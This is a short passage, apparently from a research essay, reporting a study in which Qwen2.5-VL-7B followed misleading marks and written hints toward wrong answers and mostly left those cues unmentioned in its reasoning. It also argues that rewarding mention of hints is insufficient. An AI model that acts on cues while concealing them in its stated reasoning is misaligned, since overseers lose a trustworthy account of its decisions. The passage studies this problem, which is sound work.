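Rewarding a model for mentioning the caption would not be enough either, because a model can mention misleading hints more often in its reasoning while also following them more often. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 pictures of coloured shapes that it had described correctly without hints. When marks on the picture pointed to a wrong option, the model chose that option 44 times and failed to mention the marks in 40 of those cases. When a written hint pointed to the same option as well, the model chose it 49 times and mentioned neither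 hint in six of those cases.
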